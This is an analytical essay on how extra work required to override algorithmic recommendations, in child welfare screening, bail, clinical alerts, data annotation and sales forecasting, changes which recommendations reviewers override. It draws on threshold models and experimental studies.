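# When Overriding an Algorithm Takes More Work Than Accepting It

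## What accepting and overriding a recommendation each require

Many organisations use software to recommend decisions that a person then makes. A program may propose that a county investigate a report of child neglect, that a judge release a defendant without bail, or that a doctor cancel a prescription. The person has the authority to override the recommendation, which means doing something other than what the system recommends. Accepting and overriding often take different amounts of work. Accepting may take one click, while overriding may require a written explanation, a supervisor's approval or a wait for permission. Some designers add this work deliberately, so that people think before they override. In other systems, the extra work is an unplanned result of how a form is laid out.

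### One referral, two paths

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records to estimate the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years. Hotline staff use it to help decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends an investigator to the family, or "screen out" the report, which closes it without an investigation. Suppose a teacher calls about a pupil who arrives at school hungry and unwashed. The report alleges neglect rather than what state law defines as abuse, so the county may choose whether to investigate.

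Accepting and overriding a recommendation begin with the same work. The call screener records the teacher's account, looks the family up in the county's databases, checks court records, rates risk and safety, and clicks once to run the tool. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation commissioned by the county, found that before the tool was introduced, screeners needed 25 to 35 minutes on average to gather the information and complete the report. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gave a time of 30 to 60 minutes for a typical referral.

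If this family's score falls in the top range, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the application has already selected "screen in", according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

| | Accept the default: screen in | Override it: screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Call screener | Leaves "screen in" selected and sends the report to a supervisor | Recommends screening out and sends the report to a supervisor |
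| Supervisor | Reads the report and approves | Reads the report, starts the override procedure, writes out the reasons and approves |
| Afterwards | A caseworker investigates | County staff review the override |

Much of the right-hand column comes from *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), a study that observed nine screeners and two supervisors at work. It describes the screener running the tool and then making a recommendation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) puts the recommendation before the score, although the two teams share most of their members. The order matters a little because a screener who has already recommended screening out would have to revise that recommendation to agree with the flag.

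Overriding a recommendation adds the override procedure, written reasons and later scrutiny. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that screening out a flagged referral also requires explicit supervisor approval. Much of that review is not extra work, because a supervisor reviews the screener's recommendation either way. The two supervisors whom Kawakami and colleagues observed made 14 decisions with the tool in an hour and a half, or a little over six minutes each. If writing the reasons took three minutes (an invented figure), an override would take about nine minutes and an acceptance about six.

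Those three minutes are the *net burden*, which is the time and effort an override requires minus what acceptance requires. Both choices require the six minutes of reading, so those minutes cancel out. Net burden is specific to each person, and in this example the supervisor bears nearly all of it and the screener almost none. An investigation takes far more work than writing a paragraph of reasons, but a caseworker in another office does that work, so it isn't part of the supervisor's net burden. She may still take it into account, as one supervisor did when she screened out a referral with a middling score partly to spare the caseworkers.

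### Scores, recommendations and defaults

A *score* is a prediction, such as the estimated risk of removal. A *recommendation* is the action a system proposes. The Allegheny tool shows staff only the score when it is in the middle of the range, and only a recommendation when it is at the top. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the same distinction in Kentucky, where judges already received risk levels when a 2011 law attached a recommendation to some of those levels.

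What counts as an override depends on this distinction. Cheng and colleagues suggest treating any score of 15 or more as a recommendation to investigate, although the county's approval rule began at 18. By their definition, a supervisor who closed a referral with a score of 16 overrode the tool, even though the approval rule did not apply. Counting this way combines overrides that take extra work with ones that don't.

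The *default* is the outcome that takes effect, or comes preselected, unless someone changes it. A default need not be binding. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) notes that staff don't have to screen in a flagged referral. It reports a *concurrence rate* of 61 percent for flagged referrals over about two years. The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that people override, was therefore 39 percent.

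Besides effort, the risk of blame can make overriding unattractive. Every override has an *effort cost*, whatever its outcome. It has a *blame cost* only if it turns out badly, as when a reviewer closes a report, the child comes to harm and someone asks why she ignored the flag. Staff in Allegheny also described a pressure that fits neither definition neatly. They knew that analysts held monthly meetings where they discussed how often staff overrode the flag, and some said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement to avoid overriding too often.

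### Four forms of burden

The most obvious burden is writing a reason. A *justification requirement* is a rule that a reviewer must record the reason for a decision. It is one-sided if it applies only to overrides and two-sided if it also applies to acceptances. A two-sided requirement adds much less to the net burden, because the reviewer has to write a reason either way. Ohio SACWIS's *Policy Override (family assessment) screen*, a help page for the state's child welfare record system, describes a one-sided requirement. A worker answers yes or no to a policy override, and one who answers yes then selects from a set of reasons and fills in a narrative field.

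*Sign-off* means that a second person, usually a supervisor, must approve an override before it takes effect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's flow chart of the Allegheny process, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), shows this requirement only where a worker wants to screen out a call with a high score. How much harder sign-off makes an override depends on what the second person would have done anyway, and on how hard she is to reach or persuade.

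In *escalation*, the reviewer passes the decision to someone with more authority and waits for an answer. For example, a junior doctor who wants to prescribe a restricted antibiotic may have to call an infection specialist first. Hospital software can enforce this with a *hard stop*, an alert that blocks an action either entirely or until a third party allows it.

Added time is a burden even when it involves no writing and no second person. A reviewer may have to wait through a countdown, click through more screens or look up a replacement value. Such a delay counts only if it adds more time to overriding than to accepting. Screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates that the Allegheny tool was slow to produce a score and sometimes timed out, but they needed the score before either decision, so the delay didn't add to the extra work of overriding.

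### Three workplaces

In child welfare screening, hotline staff and their supervisors make the decision, and they see a score or a protocol notice alongside the allegations and the family's history. Allegheny's staff make more than 80 such decisions a day. The pace differs between counties. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of machine learning in this kind of screening, describes a Colorado county where a team working without a model reviewed most referrals the day after they came in and decided each one after a minute or two of discussion. A five-minute override form would more than triple the time spent on a referral that takes two minutes to discuss, but would add only modestly to one that takes an hour.

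Judges usually set bail alone, and many hearings last only minutes. The judge has to predict whether a defendant released before trial will return to court and stay out of trouble. In Kentucky, the judge saw whether the defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk, but not the point total. Where overriding a bail recommendation takes extra work, the judge typically has to give a spoken or written reason for the record.

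Clinical ordering works differently because the clinician decides before any alert appears. A doctor chooses a drug and enters the order. An alert may then warn against it, and she typically deals with the alert in seconds. She overrides it by continuing with the order and accepts it by changing or cancelling the order.

Say a doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin for a patient who takes simvastatin for cholesterol. The software warns that the combination can raise the level of simvastatin in the blood and damage muscle. To override the warning, she clicks past it and perhaps picks a reason from a menu. To accept it, she cancels the order, thinks of another antibiotic, checks it against the patient's allergies, works out the dose and enters everything again. If overriding takes five seconds and accepting takes two minutes, the net burden of overriding is minus 115 seconds. A high override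 rate may partly reflect this difference in effort. It may also reflect good judgement, since the doctor may already have told the patient to stop the simvastatin for a week.

### Right and wrong recommendations

Whether an override was a good thing depends on whether the recommendation was right.

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Correct acceptance | Missed error |
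| Overridden | Mistaken override | Correct override |

The override rate is based on the total of the bottom row and doesn't show how that total is split. For example, two imaginary offices might each receive 1,000 recommendations, 150 of them wrong, and each override 200.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 150 | 150 |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Correct overrides | 130 | 30 |
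| Mistaken overrides | 70 | 170 |
| Missed errors | 20 | 120 |

Both offices have an override rate of 20 percent. Missed errors are wrong recommendations minus correct overrides, so Office A misses 20 and Office B misses 120. With these totals, the number of missed errors could range from 0 to 150. If either office began requiring written reasons and its override rate fell to 15 percent, its managers could not tell from that figure alone whether staff were making fewer mistaken overrides or catching fewer errors.

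Real offices can rarely fill in the table. McKay points out that in bail and lending, a mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision. A court finds out if a released defendant fails to appear, but it can't learn whether a detained defendant would have returned. Hotlines have a similar problem, because when a report is closed without an investigation, nobody learns what an investigator would have found.

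People also sometimes disagree about what "right" means. Several of the workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed cared mainly about whether a child was safe at the time, whereas the tool predicts events over two years. An override can therefore be right by only one of these standards.

### Net burden and its neighbours

People accept wrong recommendations for reasons unrelated to the work of overriding them. *Automation bias* is trusting the machine too much. *Alert fatigue* sets in when people have seen so many alerts that they stop attending to them. A *default effect* is the tendency to stay with a preselected option even when changing it takes almost no effort. Any of these can lead to the same recorded acceptance as the burden of overriding does.

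The extra work of overriding is easier to distinguish from other influences in a case where it is the only one. At an imaginary hotline, a supervisor opens the teacher's report and sees a recommendation to investigate above two buttons, neither preselected. It is a quiet morning and this is her first case. She reads the file, learns that a grandmother has moved in and now feeds and washes the child, and concludes that the recommendation is wrong. Nobody will hold either choice against her. Screening the report in takes one click, while screening it out requires a fifteen-minute form. She decides that an unnecessary visit would do little harm and screens the report in.

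She does not trust the machine too much, since she is sure it is wrong. She read the notice carefully, and she had no default to keep. Neither proof that the tool makes mistakes nor fewer alerts would change her decision, but a one-line form would. Allegheny's low-risk protocol is the reverse case. It sets a default by recommending that a referral be screened out, but Rittenhouse and colleagues note that staff can screen it in without a supervisor's approval.

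People do knowingly accept flawed recommendations in this way in practice. Kawakami and colleagues concluded that hotline staff may sometimes have agreed with a high-risk flag to avoid what they saw as unnecessary extra work, though the monthly meetings also put pressure on them. *OmniScribble* (2026), a study in which eight people made animated sketches with an AI system, provides a clearer example with much less at stake. Participants frequently accepted proposals they could see were imperfect because a better one was not worth the wait.

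*Bias in the Loop* (2025) comes closest to isolating the burden. Its experiment required some of the people who checked machine-made labels to supply a corrected value when they found an error, and that requirement reduced the number of corrections. Some annotators may have noticed an error and let it pass, as the supervisor did. Others may have looked less carefully because finding an error now meant having to fix it. An annotator who stops looking for that reason leaves the same record as one who trusts the machine too much, even though the burden is the cause.

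## How a small cost of overriding changes which recommendations are overridden

The supervisor who screened in a harmless report to avoid a fifteen-minute form was sure the recommendation was wrong, but the form was a greater burden to her than the unnecessary visit. In most overrides, the reviewer only suspects that the recommendation is wrong. If overriding takes extra work, she has to be surer before she does it. A simple model lets us calculate which overrides the extra work prevents and how many of them would have been good.

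### The threshold

Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong. A missed error causes a loss of L, and a mistaken override causes a loss of M. Every override also takes her a net effort of c, measured in the same units as L and M.

Accepting has an expected cost of pL. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p)M + c. Overriding is cheaper when (1 − p)M + c is less than pL, which rearranges to:

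p > (M + c) / (L + M)

The right-hand side is her threshold. If overriding takes no extra effort and the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and she overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right.

Suppose one unit of cost is ten minutes of her time, and L and M are both 10, so preventing either mistake is worth 100 minutes of work. A ten-minute override form makes c equal to 1 and raises the threshold from 0.5 to 11/20, or 0.55. This hardly changes her decisions, since she gives up only the overrides she was 50 to 55 percent sure of.

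That calculation assumes she feels the whole cost of a mistake, and few reviewers do. When a hotline supervisor screens in a family unnecessarily, the family puts up with the visit and a caseworker does the investigating, whereas the form comes out of her own afternoon. Let a be the share of L and M that she feels. Her threshold becomes:

p > M / (L + M) + c / (a(L + M))

The M / (L + M) term stays the same because a reduces the weight of both mistakes by the same factor. The effort of overriding is divided by a, so a reviewer who feels a fifth of the consequences treats a ten-minute form as if it took fifty minutes.

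| Share of consequences felt (a) | Felt cost of a missed error | Threshold with a ten-minute form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 minutes | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 20 minutes | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 10 minutes | 1 |

In the bottom row, she would have to be more than certain that the recommendation is wrong before overriding it, so she never does. In general, overrides stop once c is at least aL, which means that the form is at least as burdensome to her as a missed error. This cutoff doesn't depend on M, because someone who is certain runs no risk of a mistaken override.

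### The overrides that disappear

Take a reviewer with a = 0.2 who judges p accurately, so that 60 percent of the recommendations she gives a 60 percent chance of being wrong really are wrong. Suppose also that p takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. Over 1,600 recommendations, the form has these effects:

| | No form | Ten-minute form |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 800 | 400 |
| Correct overrides | 600 | 350 |
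| Mistaken overrides | 200 | 50 |
| Missed errors | 200 | 450 |
| All mistakes | 400 | 500 |

The 400 overrides she no longer makes are the ones where p was between 0.50 and 0.75. Their average p was 0.625, so 250 of them would have been right and 150 wrong. She also spends 4,000 minutes filling in the form for the overrides she still makes.

A manager who audited only the overrides would get the opposite impression, because 75 percent of them were correct before the form was introduced and 87.5 percent were correct afterwards. The percentage rose because the reviewer stopped making the overrides she was least sure of. The additional missed errors are among the recommendations she accepted, which the manager didn't check.

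An even spread of p from 0 to 1 is unrealistic, since it implies that half of all recommendations are wrong. But the five-in-eight figure depends only on p being spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.75. The number of overrides that disappear depends on how many cases fall in that band. If staff are nearly always either content with a recommendation or sure that it is wrong, the same form will change very little.

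The two mistakes needn't be equally bad either. Suppose closing a report that needed investigating is four times as harmful as an unnecessary visit, so M is 40 and L is still 10. Even with no form, a supervisor should override a recommendation to investigate only when p is above 0.8. The ten-minute form raises that threshold to 0.9 if a is 0.2. If p is spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9, 85 percent of the lost overrides would have been right. Each correct override prevents 10 units of harm and each mistaken one causes 40, so losing an override still does harm on average, but only 2.5 units.

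If a reviewer judges p accurately and gives the two mistakes their proper relative weight, she overrides only when doing so helps on average, so a burden that stops some of her overrides makes outcomes worse on average. In this model, a burden can improve decisions only if reviewers misjudge p or weigh the two mistakes wrongly.

### Reviewers who are too sure of themselves

Suppose reviewers overstate p by 0.2. Without a form, they override whenever the true probability that the recommendation is wrong is above 0.30. For example, they override a recommendation with a 0.35 probability of being wrong because they estimate that probability at 0.55. With the form and a = 0.2, they override only when their estimate is above 0.75, which corresponds to a true probability above 0.55.

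The form again removes 400 overrides out of 1,600 recommendations, but now the true probabilities that these overrides would have been right run from 0.30 to 0.55 and average 0.425. Only 170 of the lost overrides would have been right and 230 mistaken, so total mistakes fall from 464 to 404. The extra work partly offsets people's overconfidence by making them a little more reluctant to override.

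The form still takes more staff time than the prevented mistakes are worth. Preventing 60 mistakes is worth 6,000 minutes, but the 720 remaining overrides take 7,200 minutes at ten minutes each. The form also applies to everyone. If half the staff overstate p by 0.2 and the other half judge it accurately, the form prevents 60 mistakes in the overconfident half for every 100 it adds in the other.

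In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found this kind of overconfidence among participants in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and in some conditions they also saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They moved too little towards the estimate, almost entirely because they overrated their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to follow it. But these were members of the public with no special knowledge of the claims, and a screener who has just spoken to a child's teacher may have better grounds for her confidence.

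Beliefs can also err in the other direction. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses what happens when people misjudge how much their own information overlaps with the AI's. For instance, a screener worried by a family's four earlier referrals might treat a high-risk flag as separate confirmation, although the tool had counted the same referrals. Her p would then be too low, so she would override too seldom even without a form, and a form would make her override even less often.

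### Telling effort from blame

Fear of blame raises the threshold too, but by a different route. Let k be the blame cost of a mistaken override. The expected cost of overriding is then (1 − p)(M + k), and she overrides when:

p > (M + k) / (L + M + k)

With L and M at 10, a blame cost of 20 puts the threshold at 0.75. If she feels only a fifth of L and M, they count as 2 each and a blame cost of 4 is enough. So for this reviewer, the prospect of forty minutes' worth of blame and the certainty of a ten-minute form produce exactly the same override rate. What differs is how each cost changes as she becomes surer:

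| p | Felt gain from overriding | Effort cost | Expected blame cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |

The blame she expects for overriding shrinks as she becomes more certain that the recommendation is wrong, but the effort of overriding stays the same. If the form took twenty minutes to complete, she would stop overriding completely. If the blame doubled, her threshold would rise only to 0.83, and no amount of blame could make her accept a recommendation she knew to be wrong.

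An office would therefore need more than its override rate to tell which cost was affecting its reviewers. It could assign the form to cases at random and ask reviewers to write down p for each case before they learned whether an override would require the form. If the form reduced overrides even where p was close to 1, such as when a flag was attached to the wrong family, that would suggest effort was the cause. A drop only in doubtful cases would be harder to interpret, because a short form can also produce that pattern.

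Changing one cost at a time would be more informative than introducing a form and watching the override rate, because a new form tends to change both costs. Writing a reason takes time, and it also leaves a document that someone may later use against the reviewer, or that she may use in her own defence. The office could instead shorten an existing form while keeping the same record of who overrode what, which lowers c and leaves k unchanged. Or it could keep the form and promise that nobody would face consequences for an honest mistake.

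The pressure from Allegheny's monthly meetings is part of c in the model, even though the meetings added no work to an individual override. Staff who worried about their override count felt that pressure whether or not a given override turned out well, and a shorter form wouldn't have relieved it.

### McLaughlin and Spiess's model

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, study costs like k in detail. In their model, a designer decides when an algorithm will recommend a safe action and when it will recommend a risky one. A decision-maker then chooses an action using the recommendation and her own information. For a judge setting bail, detaining the defendant is the safe action and releasing him is the risky one. The judge and the designer agree about how bad each mistake is, except that the judge's preferences are "recommendation-dependent",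 meaning she suffers an additional loss if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

A recommendation gives this judge useful information, but it also unhelpfully raises the standard of proof she applies before disagreeing. One of the paper's examples separates these effects. The judge has a private reading of the defendant's risk between 0 and 1, and the algorithm has an independent reading on the same scale. The defendant will fail to appear or commit a crime if the two readings add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention when its reading is above 0.5.

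If the two mistakes are equally bad and the judge has no fear of blame, she releases a defendant against this advice when her own reading is 0.25 or lower. At 0.25, the chance of a bad outcome is one half. If she instead fears blame and weighs it twice as heavily as a mistake, her cut-off drops to 0.125. She then detains everyone whose reading is between the two cut-offs, although five in eight of them would have caused no trouble. This proportion matches the earlier one because her threshold on p is again 0.75.

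McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, from the designer's point of view, outcomes never improve as this extra loss grows. They also show that giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none. This happens when the algorithm has much less information than the judge and she is so afraid of contradicting it that she follows poor advice instead of using her own better information. Without the extra loss, a recommendation that she interprets correctly can't make her decisions worse on average, since she is free to disregard it.

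They expect such a loss partly because of audits, lawsuits and public anger, and they cite Alex Albright's finding that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions. They expect the pressure to fall more heavily on judges who release someone against the recommendation, since those judges may end up in the news, while a judge who detains a harmless person never learns of the mistake. But the loss could also be purely psychological. If people measure results against what the recommended action would have achieved, and feel losses twice as strongly as gains, they behave as though k were equal to M. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is then 0.67, and promising people immunity would not lower it.

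Near its end, the paper replaces blame with a flat cost on every deviation and arrives at the same threshold as the effort model, (M + c) / (L + M), capped at 1. It notes that people may then follow a recommendation they know is wrong. The paper calls this less realistic as a description of blame or loss aversion, but says it does describe a designer who imposes a cost on deviations regardless of the outcome. Requiring people to fill out a form for each override imposes this kind of cost.

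The conclusion that these costs do harm depends on the judge and the designer agreeing about L and M. If a judge cares too little about one type of mistake, pressure to follow the algorithm may bring her decisions closer to what the designer wants, even though some of her knowledge goes unused. This is similar to the overconfidence case, except that the problem is the judge's priorities.

### Withholding some recommendations

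One remedy is to give a recommendation less often when deviating from it becomes somewhat costly. McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm should do this under certain regularity conditions. For example, if judges are afraid to release defendants against its advice, the algorithm should advise detention in fewer cases.

A bigger change is to let the algorithm give no recommendation when it is unsure. In the paper's example, an algorithm advising a judge who has no fear of releasing defendants against its advice would stay neutral when its reading fell in the middle third of the range. If the judge does have that fear, the neutral zone shifts upwards, so the algorithm recommends detention for fewer defendants. The judge decides the neutral cases on her own information, with no recommendation to override. As long as a neutral answer adds no burden, some version of this scheme does at least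 as well as either the judge or the algorithm alone.

Where the algorithm shows a risk score instead of a recommendation, they suggest hiding scores near the middle of the range. This removes information, so it would be a bad idea if the judge had no fear of deviating from the algorithm. For a judge who does fear deviating, they give an example in which the benefit of hiding a narrow band of scores outweighs the loss of information. The same reasoning applies to override forms, because a reviewer who receives no recommendation has no form to fill in. Allegheny's arrangement is loosely similar, since scores in the middle of the range come without a recommendation there.

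Experiments offer some support for being selective. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) had participants each make 25 decisions in a hypothetical hiring task and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when uncertain. People using it outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone.

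In the fact-checking experiment, the effect of showing people less information seemed to depend on how much was left out. When participants had to make every decision themselves, those who saw the AI's estimates did significantly better than those who saw nothing. Participants who saw only one of three signals, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true", did about as well as those who saw the full estimates. When the computer decided the cases it was confident about, Agarwal and colleagues detected no difference between showing people its estimates for the remaining cases and hiding them. Neither experiment was designed to test a remedy for override forms. The results suggest that a system can leave out uncertain recommendations without much loss of accuracy, but they don't show how much this would help reviewers for whom overriding takes extra work.

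### When the burden changes how hard people look

So far p has been a fixed number, but in practice the reviewer arrives at it by checking, which also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when a person should check a value that software has read from a document. Checking is worthwhile only when q, the probability that the value is correct, is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the proportion of values that would still be wrong after checking, c is the cost of the check and L is the loss from an error. With c = 1, L = 10 and r = 0.05, a value is worth checking if its probability of being correct is below 85 percent. If L is only 1, with c and r unchanged, no value is worth checking.

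*Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to check each draft. Each additional minute removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, so earlier minutes remove more risk than later ones. She stops when another minute of her time is worth more than the risk it would remove, and doesn't start if the risk is low enough. When her time is more valuable, she spends less of it on each draft she checks and leaves more drafts unchecked.

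An override form makes errors less worth finding. For the reviewer with a = 0.2, catching an error is worth 2 units, or twenty minutes. If she then has to spend ten minutes on the form, catching it is worth only 1 unit. Suppose each minute of checking removes about 39 percent of the remaining risk. Without the form, she checks any recommendation with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. With the form, she checks only those with more than a 20 percent chance. If a recommendation has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, she spends 2.8 minutes checking it without the form and 1.4 minutes with it.

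In that case, the threshold model understates the damage. She never noticed some of the errors she misses, so her p was low when she accepted, and a survey asking how sure she had been would show nothing unusual. But a form might also have the opposite effect. Someone who knows she'll have to defend an override in writing may read the file more carefully before she starts, and an overconfident reviewer who does so may find that the recommendation was right. Her p would then be more accurate, and the burden could improve her decisions in a way the threshold formula leaves out.

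## Experiments that make disagreement more work

An office that introduces an override form often makes other changes at the same time, such as retraining staff or replacing software, so the form's effect is hard to isolate. An experimenter can change only the work involved in disagreeing and keep everything else the same. Researchers have done this with paid annotators, survey respondents, forecasters and students. Some gave extra work only to people who disagreed, while others gave it to everyone, and the results were quite different.

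### Supplying the right answer

For *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and three colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, labeled as the work of an AI. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Participants marked each figure correct or incorrect. A randomly chosen group also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect.

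Overriding a figure took about as much effort as accepting it, except when annotators also had to find a number in the table and type it. They had no supervisor who might later question a particular override, so fear of blame is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups.

The researchers also wanted to know whether early impressions of the AI would last, so they made the first three figures either all right or all wrong. They scored annotators only on the other seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right. Annotators who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections, missing more errors but also making fewer mistaken overrides. Their accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the others (p = 0.028). In regressions that controlled for annotators' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task, the requirement again reduced corrections and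 mistaken overrides, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

Beck and colleagues write in their abstract that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but they leave out that mistaken overrides also fell and that accuracy held up. They are more cautious in their results section, where they describe only a weak tendency to save work by underreporting errors. The experiment is good evidence that a small burden reduces overrides, but not that it made the annotators' work less accurate.

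If the two-point difference in accuracy is real, the requirement prevented more mistaken overrides than it added missed errors. Seven tables for each of 100 annotators make 700 decisions, and two percent of those is 14. Suppose the share of wrong figures that annotators accepted rose by three percentage points (an invented number). The other changes then follow:

| Per 100 annotators | Change with the requirement |
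|---|---|
| Missed errors, out of 400 wrong figures | 12 more |
| Mistaken overrides, out of 300 right figures | 26 fewer |
| Correct decisions, out of 700 | 14 more |

With these numbers, the requirement would do more harm than good if a missed error were more than twice as bad as a mistaken override. The two may be about equally bad for emissions data, but they often aren't for a drug order.

The balance also depends on how many recommendations are wrong. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, an alarming rate for most workplaces. If only one in ten had been wrong and people's error rates had changed by the same amounts, there would have been about 2 more missed errors and 55 fewer mistaken overrides per 700 decisions. People probably check differently when errors are rare, so this isn't a prediction. But when an experiment plants many errors, making overrides more work has more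 chances to cause harm than it would where the system is usually right.

Mistaken overrides may have fallen because looking for the right value is a way of checking the original. An annotator who suspects that a figure is wrong has to look for a better one, and if she can't find one, she may realise that the original was right. An override form that asks only for a reason helps less, because she can usually write something.

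Some of the tables were also very difficult. In one, the proposed figure was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21 percent of answers were correct. Anything that makes people hesitate before marking a figure wrong would improve results on a table like that. Annotators caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to apply the definitions. If the threshold model is right, the requirement should mainly have suppressed corrections of this last type of error, where people were least sure. A breakdown of its effect by type of error would test that.

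The researchers offered half the annotators a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth. In the model, people with more at stake should care less about the effort of overriding. The bonus made no meaningful difference to any measure of performance, but it was worth only 7.5 pence per person on average. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people may already have been doing their best.

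Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the annotators who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so other differences between the annotators may explain the pattern.

### What survey respondents learn

Beck and colleagues predicted the fall in corrections before collecting any data, because survey researchers already knew about similar behaviour. Two team members, Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, had studied it.

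Surveys often use filter questions to decide what to ask next. In the "interleafed" format, an interviewer might ask whether someone has bought a coat in the past year and, if so, ask when, where and for how much before moving on to shoes. In the "grouped" format, she asks about coats, shoes and everything else on the list before asking for details of any purchase. *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format* (Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues, 2011) compared the two. Most such studies have found that people say yes more often in the grouped format.

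That difference has at least two possible explanations. People in the interleafed format may learn that answering yes leads to more questions and start saying no to avoid them. Or the extra yeses in the grouped format may be false, because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer asks. Counting the yeses can't show which explanation is right.

Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, therefore ran a telephone survey on subjects covered by reliable administrative records and checked each person's answers against those records. If people were avoiding questions, the interleafed format should produce false noes. If they were being agreeable, the grouped format should produce false yeses. The researchers found strong support for avoidance, though it didn't always happen, and less support for agreeableness.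 The grouped format gave more accurate answers.

This evidence is useful because survey respondents often know the answer. Someone who bought a coat last month has little doubt about it, and nobody will blame her for saying so, but she says no because the truth would keep her on the telephone. In the threshold model, effort can keep a reviewer from overriding even when she is certain, which the prospect of blame for a mistake can't do. But respondents lose almost nothing by giving a wrong answer, while a doctor or a hotline supervisor has far more reason to put up with a few questions.

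Respondents also have to learn the pattern as they go, whereas the annotators could see on the screen that marking a figure incorrect meant entering another value. Someone who handles recommendations every workday has much longer to learn which answer is quicker. Beck and colleagues note that ten tables may have been too few to show the full effect, because corrections might feel more burdensome later in a long session.

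Survey designers can reduce the problem by grouping the filter questions. Beck and colleagues propose something similar for annotation, where one group judges whether the figures are right and another supplies the corrections. This would be harder to arrange for override forms, because only the person who overrode a recommendation knows why. An office could let its reviewers decide a batch of cases before they write any reasons. That might work at first, but regular staff would soon learn how much writing each override would require.

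### Changing a forecast

Companies often use software to forecast sales from past figures, then let staff change the forecasts. A planner might raise next month's forecast because she knows about a promotion that isn't reflected in the past figures. Goodwin (2000) ran an experiment on forecasts of this kind, where foreseeable special events disturbed an otherwise regular pattern. Earlier research had found that people changed reliable statistical forecasts unnecessarily in such cases, and that when a special event did require a change, they ignored a forecast that would have been an ideal starting point.

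Goodwin tested three remedies. The first made the statistical forecast the default, so that people had to explicitly request a change. The second required them to record a reason for any change. The third asked them for an adjustment, such as "add 20", instead of a new forecast. The first two each led people to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. Asking for adjustments was less successful.

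The two more successful methods added work only for people who wanted to disagree, so a one-sided burden can improve decisions. This fits the earlier finding that a burden can help people who override too readily. But the explicit request combined a small burden with a default, and either could have caused the improvement.

There is good evidence that forecasters override too readily. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments in which people adjusted statistical forecasts without any additional information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, people kept adjusting while a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. But adjustments based on reliable information about an event such as a promotion usually help.

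Requiring planners to give a reason may discourage bad overrides more than good ones, which a countdown of the same length would not do. A planner who knows about a promotion can explain her adjustment in five words, but one who only feels that the line on the chart looks too low has to think of something to write or admit that she has no reason. The threshold model does not include this difference, because it treats the effort of overriding as the same in every case.

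People can also disagree with a forecast by a little or a lot, which isn't true of most recommendations. If every change takes the same amount of work, planners have the most reason to skip small changes, where a mistake in either direction matters least. A hotline supervisor can't make a small change, since she either screens a report in or closes it.

A rule like this would create far more work at some companies than at others. Fildes and colleagues collected about 66,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers' planners adjusted between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts, while the retailer's adjusted 14 percent in one group of products and 8 percent in another. If the manufacturer with the 92 percent rate had required a reason only for adjustments, its planners would still have had to write one for nearly every forecast.

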